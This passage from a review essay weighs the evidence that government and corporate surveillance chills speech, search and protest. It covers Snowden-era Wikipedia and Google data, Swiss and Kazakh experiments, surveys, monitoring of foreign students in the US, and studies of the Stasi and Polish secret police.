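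Two checks support the result. Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis with only the five weeks before and after the first story, and the American effect was about as large as over the whole year. They also ran the analysis as if the leak had happened in June 2012 and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to be the cause.

Another check, on whether news coverage explained the fall, would have given the same result whether or not it did. The researchers added the weekly number of stories about the NSA and Snowden in each country to their model. The estimates stayed the same to three decimal places, so the researchers concluded that the media had not caused the change. But a count of this kind moves every search term in a country by the same amount in a given week, so it could not explain why some terms fell relative to others.

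The neutral terms are also a problem. A list of the year's top searches compiled in December will include subjects that became popular only in the second half of the year. Searches for those terms would rise after June even without the NSA revelations, and searches for sensitive terms would seem to fall by comparison. The 2012 test can't detect this if it used the same terms, because most of them had not yet become popular. The problem affects the ten-week test much less, and that test is the paper's best evidence that searches changed in June.

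The statistician Thomas Lumley raised a different doubt about the first draft in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014). He called the change in American searches "small but definite", but noted that searches on other private subjects fell similarly, so either something else was the cause or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. The 2015 draft partly answers this. In its analysis of both kinds of trouble together, American searches fell only for terms that raters linked to trouble with the government.

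### Interest in privacy faded within weeks

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* seems to contradict all this. Preibusch compared every American search on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in the weeks after the first Snowden report with those in the three weeks before it. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. When Prince George was born that July, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points in a day.

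People's reading followed the same pattern. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent and were back to normal by the second week. Views of its article on surveillance rose by 75 per cent and took until the fifth week to return to normal. Use of Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website, grew by up to 10 per cent for a few weeks, or at most 15,000 more American users.

These figures cover curiosity and self-protection, not avoidance of risky subjects, so they are compatible with the falls that Penney, and Marthews and Tucker, found. The two sets of results conflict only over how long avoidance lasted, and only if people must keep thinking about surveillance to keep avoiding risky subjects. In that case, avoidance should have faded by the autumn of 2013, along with interest in surveillance. But it could have continued after people stopped reading about the NSA if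 it had become a habit, as Penney's conformity theory allows.

Some earlier evidence comes from March 2012, when Google began to combine its data on each user from different services, amid heavy press coverage and protests from privacy groups. In conference slides published by the US consumer protection agency (FTC, 2017), a researcher reasoned that if people value anonymity, they should search less for things they want to keep private. The researcher compared searches such as "abortion", "bankruptcy" and "HIV" with harmless ones such as "weather" and "maps". Sensitive searches fell by 3 to 7 per cent relative to the others over one to two months, and health searches fell the most.

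That is close to the size of the effect Marthews and Tucker found, but here a company was watching and nobody had reason to fear the police. Perhaps any well-publicised reminder of being watched makes people a little more careful. Another possibility is that Google Trends comparisons often produce differences of a few per cent, whatever the event. The study found no difference between American states with more and fewer privacy laws, though one might expect real concern for privacy to be stronger in some states than in others.

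People may also have moved their searches elsewhere, which would be self-protection rather than a chilling effect. Marthews and Tucker point out that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, still had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. However, sensitive terms are a tiny part of all searches, so a small number of people who moved only those searches could produce a visible drop in Google searches for them. Tor's worldwide user numbers rose about fivefold in the summer and autumn of 2013, but Preibusch attributes the September surge to cybercriminals.

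### Other explanations for the drop

The strongest alternative explanation to fear is the news. On 15 April 2013, about seven weeks before the first NSA story, two bombs exploded at the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Many people would have looked up terrorism and homemade bombs in the following weeks, and some of the fall in June may have been that interest wearing off. Penney removed the Hamas page as an outlier because its spikes were enormous, but a moderate rise across many articles in April and May would not have stood out.

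Readership of the 30 sensitive articles was climbing fast. Penney's fitted line rises from about 470,000 views a month in January 2012 to more than 850,000 in May 2013. If that trend had continued until August 2014, the articles would have had nearly 1.3 million views a month, almost three times as many as at the start. It seems more likely that the growth would have slowed or reversed even without a leak, in which case Penney's method overstates the loss.

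The news explanation fits the Google data less well. Marthews and Tucker's ten-week comparison starts in early May, after the Boston coverage peaked, and still shows a fall. This is a good reason to think that at least some people avoided sensitive subjects because of the leak.

The time of year may have added to the drop in Wikipedia traffic. Many students stop studying in June, and Penney cites a survey in which 52 per cent of college students used Wikipedia frequently. Six of the 15 months after the leak were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before it, and the model does not adjust for season. Comparison articles correct for this only if students read them as much as they read the terrorism articles.

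Readers were also moving from computers to phones. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praises Penney's care with the statistics but notes that the study counted only desktop views. But Penney's total for the whole of English Wikipedia covers all platforms, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened to the terrorism articles. Readers who switched to phones were still included in the total but were no longer included in the article counts.

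This matters most for the claim that the chill lasted. In the table, articles on airports and power grids lost desktop readers after June 2013 at about the same rate as articles on terrorism. Few people are afraid to be seen reading about airports, so the slow decline after the leak looks more like a change of device than a lasting fear. But a gradual move to phones can't explain a sudden drop in a single month, so this objection doesn't apply to the June figure.

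Google also changed its results page during these years, showing more facts, often from Wikipedia, next to the links. A searcher who gets the answer there doesn't visit the article. Google introduced its Hummingbird search system in late summer 2013, too late to cause a fall in June but early enough to affect the later trend.

A small design change can reduce Wikipedia page views by about as much as the 5 per cent drop that people attribute to fear of surveillance. *Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views* (Xie, Johnson and Gomez, 2019) examines a feature that shows readers the start of an article when they move the mouse over a link. Trials led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to expect a loss of 4.7 per cent of page views in English and 3.0 per cent in German. The feature arrived in 2018, so it did not affect page views in the Snowden period.

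### Whether readers came back

A group of students later repeated Penney's analysis with data up to 2019. They found that readership of the terrorism articles eventually grew as fast as it had before the leak. They saw no clear effect for the same subjects in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, or in Google Trends.

The students' finding of a recovery deserves little weight. They joined two sources of page counts, an unofficial one for the early years and Wikipedia's own from 2016, and the early source recorded no views at all for many articles on some days. The recovery appears suddenly where the sources change. Wikipedia's own counts can also include phones, so some of the "returning" readers may never have left. Page views could also return to their old rate of growth without returning to their old level. The results for other languages are more interesting, because Marthews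 and Tucker found a fall in searches outside the United States, but those results need a better test than a student project with patchy data.

No stronger replication appears to have been published since, but researchers still cite the effect with confidence. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, states as fact that the revelations made people less likely to look at certain sensitive topics. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that people probably avoided some sensitive subjects in the weeks after June 2013. The drop could have been a few per cent or considerably more, and whether it lasted a year is unknown.

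Penney's comparison covers 32 months, but Xie and colleagues consider simple before-and-after comparisons most reliable over about a week. They offer a better method, which forecasts what would have happened without the event and gives a range of uncertainty around the forecast. The forecast is based on many related series, such as visits that the event could not have affected. The method performed well when they tested it on the link previews, whose effect was roughly known from the earlier trials.

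Applying this to June 2013 would require daily page counts, separated by country and device. Daily counts would show whether the drop began on 6 June, when the internet surveillance stories broke, or earlier, when the Boston news faded. Separating the countries would show whether Americans reacted more than others. Counting phones and computers separately would remove the largest doubt about the later decline.

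Even perfect page counts would not show why people's reading changed. To find out, researchers would need to follow the browsing records of the same consenting people over several years and have some measure of when each person learned about the surveillance. If those who heard about it early changed their reading early, and those who never heard about it didn't change, fear of surveillance would be a much better explanation than the news or the season. The same records would show how many people went back to their old habits and how long that took.

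## What people say when they feel watched

Experiments and surveys can link people's silence to surveillance more directly than page counts can, but the two methods give very different estimates. In experiments, a reminder of surveillance typically changes the answers of a few people in a hundred. In surveys, between a sixth and three quarters of people say they hold back or expect to.

### A Swiss experiment

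In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in the autumn of 2023. Each person received 19 prompts on a phone or computer, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants had a 70 per cent chance of receiving a version about data collection and a 30 per cent chance of receiving one that didn't mention it. For example, one article that didn't mention data collection covered a new abortion ban in some American states, while its counterpart described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them. The researchers told participants that the study was about online news.

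After reading, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. For some subjects they were also asked a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, and could reply that they didn't feel comfortable answering.

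Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points when the article was about data collection. That is roughly an eighth of the standard deviation, which the study's variance figures imply is about 1.3 points. The odds ratio was 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for answering the personal question. If 60 per cent of people would normally search, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.87 gives odds of about 1.3, or about 57 per cent. If 90 per cent would normally answer a personal question, the 0.77 ratio lowers that to about 87 per cent. These odds ratios describe the change for a given person, and the change in the overall share is a little smaller.

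For most people, the estimated change in comfort with sharing opinions ranged from a fall of 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. By these estimates, about one person in six didn't become less comfortable. Festic and colleagues call the rare increases a "warming effect" and suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by exercising that freedom.

The study is good evidence that the articles about data collection made people more cautious, but weaker evidence that feeling watched was the reason, because people felt only slightly more watched after reading them. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.69 after a harmless article and 3.77 after one about data collection, and the adjusted difference was only 0.04. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much. The articles may have done more than remind people of surveillance. The one about period-tracking apps described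 a specific danger and what other women were doing about it, which could make readers careful about that subject without making them feel more watched in general.

The experiment may also understate the change in feeling. Participants who read a harmless article had usually read a worrying one a few days before, and their sense of being watched rose over the six weeks whichever version they read. That would shrink the gap between the two conditions.

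The researchers dropped two of the 19 subjects, online grooming and household electricity use, because people felt no more watched after reading the data collection version than after reading the harmless one. The average difference was so small that, with fewer than 800 readers per subject, about two of the 19 would fail by chance even if the articles worked equally well on every subject. This makes dropping them less suspicious than it sounds, but also not much of a quality check.

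### Whether the caution builds up

Büchi and colleagues had proposed that repeated reminders gradually reduce people's willingness to communicate. The Swiss data allow two rough tests of this, but neither is conclusive.

The first compares people who happened to get more of the worrying articles with people who got fewer. Festic and colleagues found that people who got more were less comfortable searching, but found no clear difference for opinions or personal questions. The comparison was unlikely to detect one because the groups differed little in exposure. Each prompt had a 70 per cent chance of showing a worrying article, so nearly everybody saw between 9 and 17 of them. For opinions, the margin of error includes both no effect and an effect several times larger than that of a single article.

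The second test follows everyone over time. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from the same experiment. Between the first prompt and the last, the average sense of being watched rose from 3.53 to 3.80, but comfort with voicing opinions also rose, from 2.45 to 2.88. If feeling watched steadily silenced people, that comfort should have fallen. Comfort with answering personal questions did decline slightly. Participants may have come to trust the study, and the topics changed from prompt to prompt. Because no group received only harmless articles, the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated reminders from the effect of taking part for six weeks.

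In 2024 the researchers invited 33 participants to discuss their results in person. Some thought they held back more in everyday life than in the experiment, because they trusted the university, and nobody thought the reverse. This suggests the experiment understates the effect, though people's impressions of their own caution have the same weaknesses as survey answers.

### The same test under an authoritarian government

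Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, ran a similar test in Kazakhstan, where internet users have more to fear from their government than they do in Switzerland. The Kazakh authorities had arrested thousands of people after mass protests in January 2022, and hundreds had died. In 2019 the government had briefly made people install a certificate that let it decrypt their internet traffic.

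In November 2023, 5,025 people took Karpa's online survey. A third first read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, a third read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read ordinary instructions. Everyone was then asked whether certain things were justified, including protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They could also choose "prefer not to answer".

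The surveillance reminder raised the share of respondents who preferred not to answer by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. Most of the effect came from the question on protest, where refusals rose from 28.6 to about 32.6 per cent. Taken alone, the result for the question on sanctions was not statistically significant, and the result for the question on the invasion was borderline.

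Even a small rise in the share of people who withhold their opinion can distort what a population seems to believe. Without the reminder, 37 per cent of those who gave an opinion on the invasion called it justified. With the reminder, 40 per cent did, mostly because fewer people called it unjustified. The result for that question was borderline, so the three-point difference shouldn't be given much weight, but it shows how a government could appear more popular even though nobody had changed their mind.

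The promise of encryption made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it, and notes that the promise may have been less striking than the warning. A simpler explanation is that people who had lived through the 2019 episode didn't believe the promise. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show that chilling effects accumulate without recovery, though Karpa reads the result as support for that idea.

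The effect in Kazakhstan is about as large as the Swiss effect on searching, but the outcomes measured are different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Any lasting effect of Kazakhstan's government would show up mainly in the 29 to 32 per cent who refused to answer the political questions even without a reminder, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them were afraid.

### Unpopular opinions

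In an influential American experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, tested whether surveillance silences people who think they are in the minority. She was particularly interested in how surveillance affects social media posts. In a 2016 piece for Slate, she explained that posting, joining forum discussions and reading the news can help people learn what they need to know to vote or protest.

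Social Science Space's *Measuring the Damage Surveillance Does to Democracy* (2016) describes a study of 224 American adults. A random group saw a subtle reminder of government surveillance. Everyone then saw a fictional headline about US airstrikes on the Islamic State in Iraq. Participants said how they thought most Americans would feel about the strikes and whether they would give their own opinion publicly.

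The reminder of surveillance made people less willing to speak if they thought most Americans disagreed with them, but it did not reduce willingness across the group as a whole. News coverage still presented this as proof that surveillance silences people. The surveillance seems instead to have strengthened the spiral of silence, which fits Penney's view that people who feel observed move towards what they think is the norm.

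The effect was strongest among participants who approved of government monitoring and almost absent among those who opposed it. This raises a problem for surveys, in which critics of surveillance tend to report the most self-censorship. Perhaps critics notice and resent a pressure that supporters give in to without noticing. But the result depends on the combination of a reminder, a person's sense of the majority and their view of surveillance. A sample of 224 people is small for such a result, and results of this kind often fail to replicate.

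A later experiment by Stoycheff, published in 2023 with 540 American participants, compared a website privacy policy that disclosed cookies, the small files that let a site track its visitors, with one that disclosed content moderation. Both policies caused negative feelings, but only the cookie policy made people less willing to take part in politics online. Adding a national security justification lowered some of the fear but did not reduce the chilling effect. This counts against the idea that fear alone explains the effect, though a general dislike of being tracked might explain it.

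### Studies that found little or nothing

Festic and colleagues summarise several studies with weaker or opposite results. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about data collection or practical privacy skills. Neither lesson significantly changed their behaviour, and the students who had learned facts reported less self-censorship over time. This suggests that knowing about surveillance is not enough to chill people. Facts about data collection may worry people less than a news story about someone harmed by their data, or they may replace vague fears with a more accurate idea of the risk.

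Maaß and co-authors (2024) studied the NetzDG, a German law meant to reduce hate speech on social media. They compared more than 7 million comments written before and after the law took effect, on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and news outlets. The share of comments deleted rose slightly in the first two months, but people didn't write fewer comments and the tone hardly changed. Unlike most of the experiments, this study observed real speech on a large scale. But it is mainly evidence against a chilling effect from vague laws, because the NetzDG put pressure on platforms and didn't expose users to a new watcher.

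In Hong Kong, Mak and co-authors (2024) surveyed the same 504 people before and after the national security law came into force. They found no direct effect of the law on political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government were more afraid of it, and that fear was associated with stricter privacy settings and more political activity. People who protect themselves may feel safe enough to keep talking, which can offset a chilling effect. The study may also understate the law's effect, because it would have missed anyone who emigrated, closed their account or became too nervous to answer a second survey about politics. The law probably affected these people most.

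### Why surveys give larger numbers

For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney surveyed 1,212 American internet users in March 2014, about nine months after the first Snowden stories. Penney asked how they would react to several hypothetical situations: the government monitoring online activity, an internet company doing so, a vague law against cyberbullying, a legal notice sent to them personally about something they had posted, and a legal notice sent to a friend.

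| Situation | Less likely to speak or write on certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% | 59% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| Friend receives a notice | not reported | 76% | 77% |
| Vague cyberbullying law | 39% | 69% | no total reported |
| Company surveillance | not reported | 61% | 65% |

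The personal threat had the largest effect on speech, as Penney's later theory would predict. More people expected to become careful than to say less, which also fits a theory in which conformity is more common than silence. But respondents chose between "more likely" and "less likely" for the first column and agreed or disagreed with a statement for the others, and people tend to agree with statements. "More careful" is also easy to agree to because it could mean anything from rereading a post before sending it to dropping a subject for good.

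Other surveys ask people what they already do. The Intercept (2016) cites PEN America's finding that one in six writers had curbed their content. Festic and colleagues review a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users by Latzer and colleagues, which found that between 20 and 45 per cent held back, depending on the activity. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) cites a later Swiss survey in which a majority held back at least occasionally. That is an easy standard to meet, and the figure rises further if holding back in any one activity counts.

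These survey figures and the experimental ones can both be right because they measure different things. Surveys measure how many people ever hold back, while most experiments estimate how much one more reminder changes average behaviour. Suppose 40 in 100 people hold back, and each of them drops one post in ten. If everyone would otherwise post equally often, the survey figure would be 40 per cent, but the number of posts would fall by only 4 per cent.

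Experiments also miss what people had stopped saying before they took part. The Swiss participants scored above 3.5 out of 5 on feeling watched at the first prompt, so total self-censorship could be large even though the measured effect was small.

Surveys are biased in the other direction, because their questions mention surveillance as the cause and people who hold back for several reasons can easily agree. In a US Commerce Department survey of 41,000 households that used the internet, 29 per cent of those worried about government data collection had held back opinions, according to AlterNet's *The Nefarious Surveillance State Dangerously Inhibits Self-Expression and a Healthy Democracy*. So had 16 per cent of those who weren't worried. Fear of the government can't explain the second figure, so it probably doesn't explain all of the first. The 13-point gap is a fairer upper guess for the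 effect of that fear, and even part of the gap may reflect other differences between people who worry and people who don't.

In Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'*, Hampton and co-authors asked 1,801 American adults in 2013 whether they would discuss the Snowden revelations. People were more willing to do so in person than on social media, and those who thought their social media friends disagreed with them were less willing in both settings. Researchers often list this survey among studies of chilling effects, but surveillance was the topic people were asked about discussing, and the survey didn't test whether it made them less willing to speak.

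Surveys that relate one answer to another have a similar problem. Daoust-Braun and colleagues found that among 898 Swiss users, those who noticed data collection more often also held back more. The link was no weaker among people who had a strong need to communicate or felt that others expected them to. Anxious people may both notice more and say less, so noticing isn't necessarily the cause. In a survey of 484 Turkish users of X by Oz and Yanik (2024), people who felt more watched by the government were less willing to give opinions, especially if they had poor privacy skills. Unlike in Stoycheff's first experiment, it made no difference whether they thought the majority agreed with them. People who fear prosecution may care less about what others think, although a single survey can't establish that.

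### Who holds back most

When people say which groups surveillance chills the most, they often confuse the groups that already speak the least with those that fall silent when reminded that they are being watched.

In the Swiss experiment, women, older people and people with less education were less comfortable sharing opinions and searching, whichever article they read. The gap between women and men in comfort sharing opinions was 0.36 points, about twice the effect of an article on data collection. But Festic and colleagues found no sign that these groups reacted more strongly to the articles, although they couldn't get a reliable answer for searching and personal questions.

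Penney reports that women and younger people are more likely to be chilled, and repeats in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) that certain groups are more affected. For government surveillance, the data support only the claim about age. Younger people reported more caution, but the association was weak, and gender made no difference to speaking, searching or sharing. Women expected to react more strongly than men when they or a friend received a legal notice, and were somewhat more careful about what they said when a company was watching.

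The American survey suggests that young people react more, while the Swiss experiment finds no difference in reaction by age, though older people were less comfortable throughout. These results needn't conflict. Older people may already avoid posting about sensitive subjects, so a new reminder would have less effect on what they post.

The same distinction is clearer in Kazakhstan. People who followed foreign media were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to refuse to answer a political question, yet the surveillance reminder raised their refusal rate by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points for everyone else. Karpa thinks people who followed foreign media better understood which answers were risky, but notes that the others may already have been silent. A university education made no significant difference. If this pattern holds elsewhere, surveillance has its largest chilling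 effect on people who would otherwise speak up, and looking only at who speaks least would miss them.

Similarly, respondents in the United States who paid more attention to news about the NSA expected to be more cautious under government surveillance in every activity Penney analysed. They may have become cautious because of the news, or followed it because they were already worried.

### Foreign students and immigrants in the United States

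American monitoring of foreigners' social media combines surveillance with a personal threat, because a student on a visa can lose the right to stay in the country. In June 2025 the State Department also began telling student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public. The Hong Kong respondents seem to have tightened their privacy settings and kept talking, but these applicants no longer have that option.

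The most detailed findings on this come from a court case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, in which organisations of academics challenged the arrest and attempted deportation of foreign students and scholars over pro-Palestinian speech. Officials testified that government analysts had compiled reports on protesters, many of whose names came from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel. In September 2025, after a trial, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. He found that officials had targeted a few people, rather than everyone who held such views, to frighten the rest into silence, and that the effect on speech was continuing.

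Foreign professors testified that they had given up protests, writing and travel. Courts can test such testimony by cross-examination, unlike survey answers, so it is good evidence that a chill existed. But it doesn't show how common the chill was, or how much of it came from monitoring rather than from watching masked agents arrest a student.

The closest thing to a measurement is the United Auto Workers' survey, in which more than 60 per cent of those aware of the monitoring programme said they had changed what they did on social media. The similarity to the 62 per cent in Penney's survey who expected to speak less under government surveillance means little, because the union asked people with a stake in its lawsuit, and "changed" can cover anything from deleting an account to adjusting a privacy setting. No researcher appears to have published a count of visa holders' posts before and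 after the programme became known, with a comparison group.

### How to measure the effect on real speech

A count of political posts by foreign students and citizens at the same universities would be the most useful addition to this evidence. Both groups read the same news and care about many of the same causes, but only the foreign students risk losing a visa. If both groups posted less about politics in the spring of 2025, campus discipline or fatigue would be a likely cause. If only the foreign students did, fear of the government would be the better explanation. Researchers would have to include deleted posts and closed accounts, judge what the posts said as well as how many there were, and find out how much of the conversation had moved to private messages.

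But collecting these posts means building the kind of file the students fear. A platform already holds the data and could publish only the totals. It could also detect some of what users type but never post. Facebook's own researchers counted such abandoned posts as early as 2013.

A randomised trial on real posts would give a clearer answer, but it would have to be far larger than the existing studies. A simple trial needs about 4,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 57 per cent in people's willingness to search. Political posts are rarer, so detecting the same proportional fall takes more people. If 10 per cent of people write one in a given week and a reminder of surveillance lowers that to 9.5 per cent, the trial needs about 55,000 people in each group. It would also have to follow them for months to find out whether they went back to posting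 as before.

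## Association, trust and protest under secret police and digital surveillance

Experiments and surveys study people one at a time, but members of a group need more than a willingness to speak. They have to find each other, share things that could get them into trouble, and believe that the others will turn up. Some of the best records of what heavy surveillance does to groups come from communist Eastern Europe, where the secret police kept detailed files on their own work that historians can now read.

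### Trust after the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on unofficial informers who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch asked whether people from places with more informers trusted others less after Germany reunified in 1990. Simply comparing counties can't answer this, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already poor or hostile to the state.

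The researchers dealt with this in two steps. First, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which had much in common but answered to different Stasi offices. East Germany had 15 districts, each divided into counties. The districts couldn't make laws, and the central government decided nearly everything, but each Stasi district office chose how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more heavily than others.

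Neighbouring counties can still differ for local reasons. The share of informers in the population differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border and 0.121 points between neighbours in the same district, so most of a typical gap would have existed without the border. To isolate the rest, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. They predicted each county's share of informers from the average share in the other counties of its district, then related people's later lives only to the predicted part. Local trouble in one county can't easily change the average of the others. The method would still fail if something else that affected people's lives, such as better schools, changed at the same border, so it matters that districts had no power to make policy.

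The data on people's later lives come from a long-running household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. The researchers assigned each person to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 residents. The table shows the estimated effect of adding one standard deviation, or about 14 informers per 10,000 residents.

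| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Political engagement | −0.18 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Share of time spent unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | −84 euros, or about 5 per cent |

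The loss of trust is small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person from a more heavily watched county would rank about 46th from the bottom among 100 people from a less watched one, instead of 50th. The loss of income is larger than this might suggest, and Lichter and colleagues compare it to the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling. They think mistrust led people to invest less in education. But the Stasi also kept suspected dissidents out of university and blocked their promotions, which could have lowered incomes without any change in trust.

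The researchers tested whether the counties with more informers already differed before the Stasi existed, and found no significant differences in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1930s. But this test is not very precise. For unemployment in 1933, the margin of error allows a gap of more than half a standard deviation between counties.

The survey first asked about trust in strangers in 2003, and East Germans had been able to read their own Stasi files since 1992. Some of the mistrust may therefore come from what people found in the files rather than from what they felt under the dictatorship. The study also can't show how trusting East Germans would have been without informers, because every county had them.

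### Police and strikes in Poland

The best-known evidence that surveillance can provoke protest comes from Hager and Krakowski's study of communist Poland, which they have since corrected in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2024). Their original article, published in print in 2022, covered the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, in southern Poland. It reported that municipalities with more secret police officers had more strikes by Solidarność, the independent trade union that led the opposition in the 1980s, but less sabotage. The researchers measured sabotage by how little people got done on "voluntary" Saturday shifts that were compulsory in practice.

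When Hager and Krakowski compared the same municipality in different years, each additional officer was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more strikes. But the authorities could have sent officers to places where they expected trouble. To rule this out, the researchers used Catholic priests who became spies as an instrument. In the early years of the regime, the secret police pressured some priests into spying, often by threatening to reveal compromising information, and these priests helped recruit other informers. The Church had usually assigned priests to parishes to fill vacancies, without knowing who would give in. The researchers therefore argue that whether a town had a priest who became a spy was close to chance, and that a priest who spied in the 1950s could affect strikes in the 1980s only through the police network he helped build.

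The police chose which priests to pressure, so recruitment was not entirely random. But Hager and Krakowski found that earlier protests and sabotage did not predict where priests became spies.

Hager and Krakowski proposed two reasons why surveillance would cause protest. One was anger, the emotion that dissidents' testimonies linked most closely with being watched. The other was that mutual suspicion gave people a reason to prove their loyalty to the opposition. In 1977 an activist named Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that it included an opposition group. The group's members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He agreed, and they let him into the group. The study drew on 62 testimonies by dissidents and 20 interviews, but people too frightened to resist are unlikely to appear in dissidents'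 testimonies.

The correction lists three errors, and the first matters most. The instrumental-variable analysis has two stages. The first uses the number of priests who spied in a municipality to predict its number of officers, and the second relates strikes to that prediction. Both stages should adjust for the same background factors, such as wealth, but the original adjusted for them only in the first. The predicted number of officers therefore partly reflected those factors, so the estimated effect of the police on strikes included the effects of those factors too.

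With the adjustment in both stages, the effect of an additional officer on protest falls from 0.154 standard deviations to 0.038. The margin of error is about 0.10, so the true effect could be zero. The effect on sabotage becomes more negative, moving from −0.128 to −0.171. Town size may explain part of the drop for protest, because the study counts strikes rather than strikes per resident, and larger towns would tend to have more of both strikes and police.

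The second error was that the analysis used slightly different background factors from those the article listed. Using the listed factors gives almost the same estimate for protest (0.039) and a somewhat larger one for sabotage (−0.209). The third error was an unclear note about how the researchers averaged their data over several years, and correcting it changes no result. The corrections also weaken two backup tests that used other versions of the priest instrument. Neither test now shows a significant effect on protest, and one no longer shows a significant effect on sabotage.

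Hager and Krakowski reply that the corrected analysis covers few municipalities and that their other evidence still supports the link with protest. This is true, but most of that evidence shows only that police presence and strikes were correlated, and the instrument was supposed to show which caused which. The Polish study is therefore no longer strong evidence that surveillance provoked protest, though it doesn't show the opposite either.

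The result for sabotage is more robust, but the dates don't fit Hager and Krakowski's explanation for it. They argued that Solidarność leaders kept their members from sabotage so that the government would have no excuse to use force. The sabotage data cover 1975 to 1979, however, and the union was founded in 1980. Earlier dissident groups may have had similar rules, but fear of the police is a simpler explanation.

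### Secret police in 111 countries

Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, found that non-democratic countries see less protest when they have a secret police. Their data cover 3,251 country-years from 111 countries between 1962 and 2010, and they measured protest with a score that combines eight datasets. They compared each country's years with a secret police to its years without one, adjusting for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War.

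The protest score was 0.27 lower when a secret police existed. The units have no everyday meaning, but this difference is larger than the fall in South Africa's score after its first multiparty elections in 1994, when the anti-apartheid movement had achieved its main aim.

This result covers only secret police agencies that both spied on political opponents and used violent methods such as arbitrary arrest and torture, so it doesn't isolate the effect of surveillance. Other changes may also coincide with an agency's opening or closing. A ruler who abolishes the secret police may be relaxing other controls too, and protest could rise for that reason. Comparing only years under the same regime helps with this problem but makes the estimate less precise.

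### Fewer political prisoners

Xu's research on China, described earlier, found that digital surveillance led to more arrests. By contrast, Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, found that East German counties with more informers per resident between 1984 and 1988 had fewer political imprisonments the following year. An increase from a low to a high level of informers was associated with about five fewer imprisonments.

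Steinert's explanation starts from two mistakes police can make. They can arrest people who are not dissidents, or they can miss people who are. Precision is the share of those arrested who are dissidents, and recall is the share of dissidents whom the police arrest. Suppose a county has 100 dissidents, and the police suspect 300 people, including 90 of the dissidents. Arresting every suspect would give a recall of 90 per cent but a precision of only 30 per cent. With better information, the police could arrest 95 people, 90 of them dissidents. Recall would stay the same, precision would rise to about 95 per cent, and the police would hold less than a third as many prisoners.

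So as its information improves, a government that would rather jail the innocent than miss an opponent makes fewer arrests, while one that arrests people only when it is fairly sure makes more. This could reconcile Steinert's result with Xu's, but Steinert studied only East Germany and did not test the theory on a government of the second kind.

The Stasi also used an alternative to prison that it called "decomposition". Its agents sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, entered dissidents' homes and removed objects to unsettle them, and made employers demote them. Informers inside dissident groups spread rumours about other members to stop the groups from organising. Steinert found more decomposition where there were more informers, although this result, unlike the one for imprisonment, loses statistical significance in several checks. If it is right, a fall in the number of prisoners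 could hide an increase in attacks on the trust that groups need.

Imprisonment may also have fallen because people in heavily watched counties dissented less, leaving the Stasi fewer people to jail. Steinert doubts that this explains much, since many East Germans didn't learn that someone had spied on them until the files opened. Lichter and colleagues lean towards thinking that people had noticed the difference in surveillance, because districts with more informers later had more requests to see the files. If Steinert is right, the informers must have damaged trust mainly by harming particular people, or through what the files later revealed, and less through a general feeling of being watched.

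### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Choulis and colleagues compare years with and without a secret police, while the Polish study compares places and years in a country that had one throughout. A secret police could reduce protest across a country even if adding an officer in one town led to a strike there.

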